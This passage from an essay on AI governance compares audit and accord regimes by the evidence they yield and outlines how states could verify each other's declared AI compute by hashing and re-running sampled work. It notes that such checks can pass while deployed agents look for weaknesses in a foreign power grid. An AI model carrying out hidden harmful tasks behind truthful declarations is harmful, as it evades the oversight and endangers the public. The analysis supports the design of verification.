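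Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. According to METR's *Notes*, it covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, so it is aimed at OpenAI rather than a company that builds an agent on OpenAI's model. An audit of a developer mainly provides evidence of controls, meaning whether the company has and follows the safety procedures it describes. It also provides evidence of conduct if the auditor examines what the agents did, and evidence of deployment if the auditor matches builds to hashes. Yearly audits are slow for this purpose, since GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all appeared within about five months in 2026.

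California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, so the evidence it calls for is about auditors rather than agents. A registry could help companies find auditors and help the public complain about bad ones. It does not settle who picks the auditor, and Reuters found that experts were worried because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An auditor's entry, like the entry for agent 4711 on Ethereum, shows that somebody registered but not how good the auditor's work is.

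The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. These are all controls, so how much the accord reveals about a company's conduct depends on what the company agrees with its auditor. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as fulfilling the accord, and thezvi considers those agreements too weak.

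| Rule | Deployment | Controls | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (December 2027 and August 2028) | New assessment after a substantial change, but no proof of the running build | Logging and a monitoring system | Performance data, mostly from the provider |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | If the auditor checks it | Main subject of the audit | If the auditor examines it |
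| California AB 1405 | No | No, it concerns the auditors | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | If the company and auditor agree on it | Internal controls, auditor, board committee | If the company and auditor agree on it |

The rules have little connection to the technology in the earlier cases. A company could satisfy an auditor about its procedures without ever attesting a build. Even if it attested every reply, it could still fail the audit because nobody read the alerts. An auditor could connect the rules to the technology by also asking for the hash of every build that ran during the year, with the test results and incidents for each.

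### Checking another government's data centres

If two governments agreed to limit some kind of AI development, neither would accept the other's word or be able to send in auditors with unrestricted access to the other's computers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how such agreements could be verified. Part of this is checking another state's declared workloads, meaning the jobs it says its AI chips have been doing.

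In outline, the check could work like this:

1. The prover, the state under inspection, declares its data centres and the number of chips in each.
2. While the chips work, it records hashes of the code, data, model weights and outputs. It hands these over before it knows which parts the other side will check.
3. The verifier, the other state, picks some stretches of work at random.
4. A facility that both sides trust, and from which neither can smuggle out data, repeats those stretches and compares the results with the hashes.
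5. The verifier adds up the computing time for all declared jobs and compares it with what the chips could have done.

If 5 percent of the stretches are falsely declared, checking 59 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration. The last step is meant to catch work that the prover never declared. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 300,000 chip-days. If the declared jobs account for 285,000, the verifier will want to know what happened to the other 15,000, which could be idle time, repairs or a secret training run. Chips in an undeclared building would not appear in the total, so the verifier also needs other ways to find them, such as sales records and intelligence.

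Attestation by the chips themselves would take less computation than repeating the work, but rival states could rely on it less. The state under inspection holds the hardware and has the means to attack it, and it may suspect that a chip made by the other side's industry contains a back door. Repeating the work raises the problem of rounding errors again, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how far the results may differ.

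Even a perfect check of this kind is evidence only of deployment. Suppose a state declares that a data centre spent March running agents on a certain model, and the repeated stretches match. The verifier then knows that the declared model did the declared amount of work. The check would still pass if the agents had spent the month looking for weaknesses in a foreign power grid, because the state truthfully declared which program ran. To learn what the agents did, the verifier would need to examine their outputs, which are likely to include the data centre's most sensitive material. The two governments could let an agreed classifier examine the outputs inside the trusted facility and release only a verdict. But they would first have to agree on what counts as misconduct, and each might want an exception for its own intelligence services.
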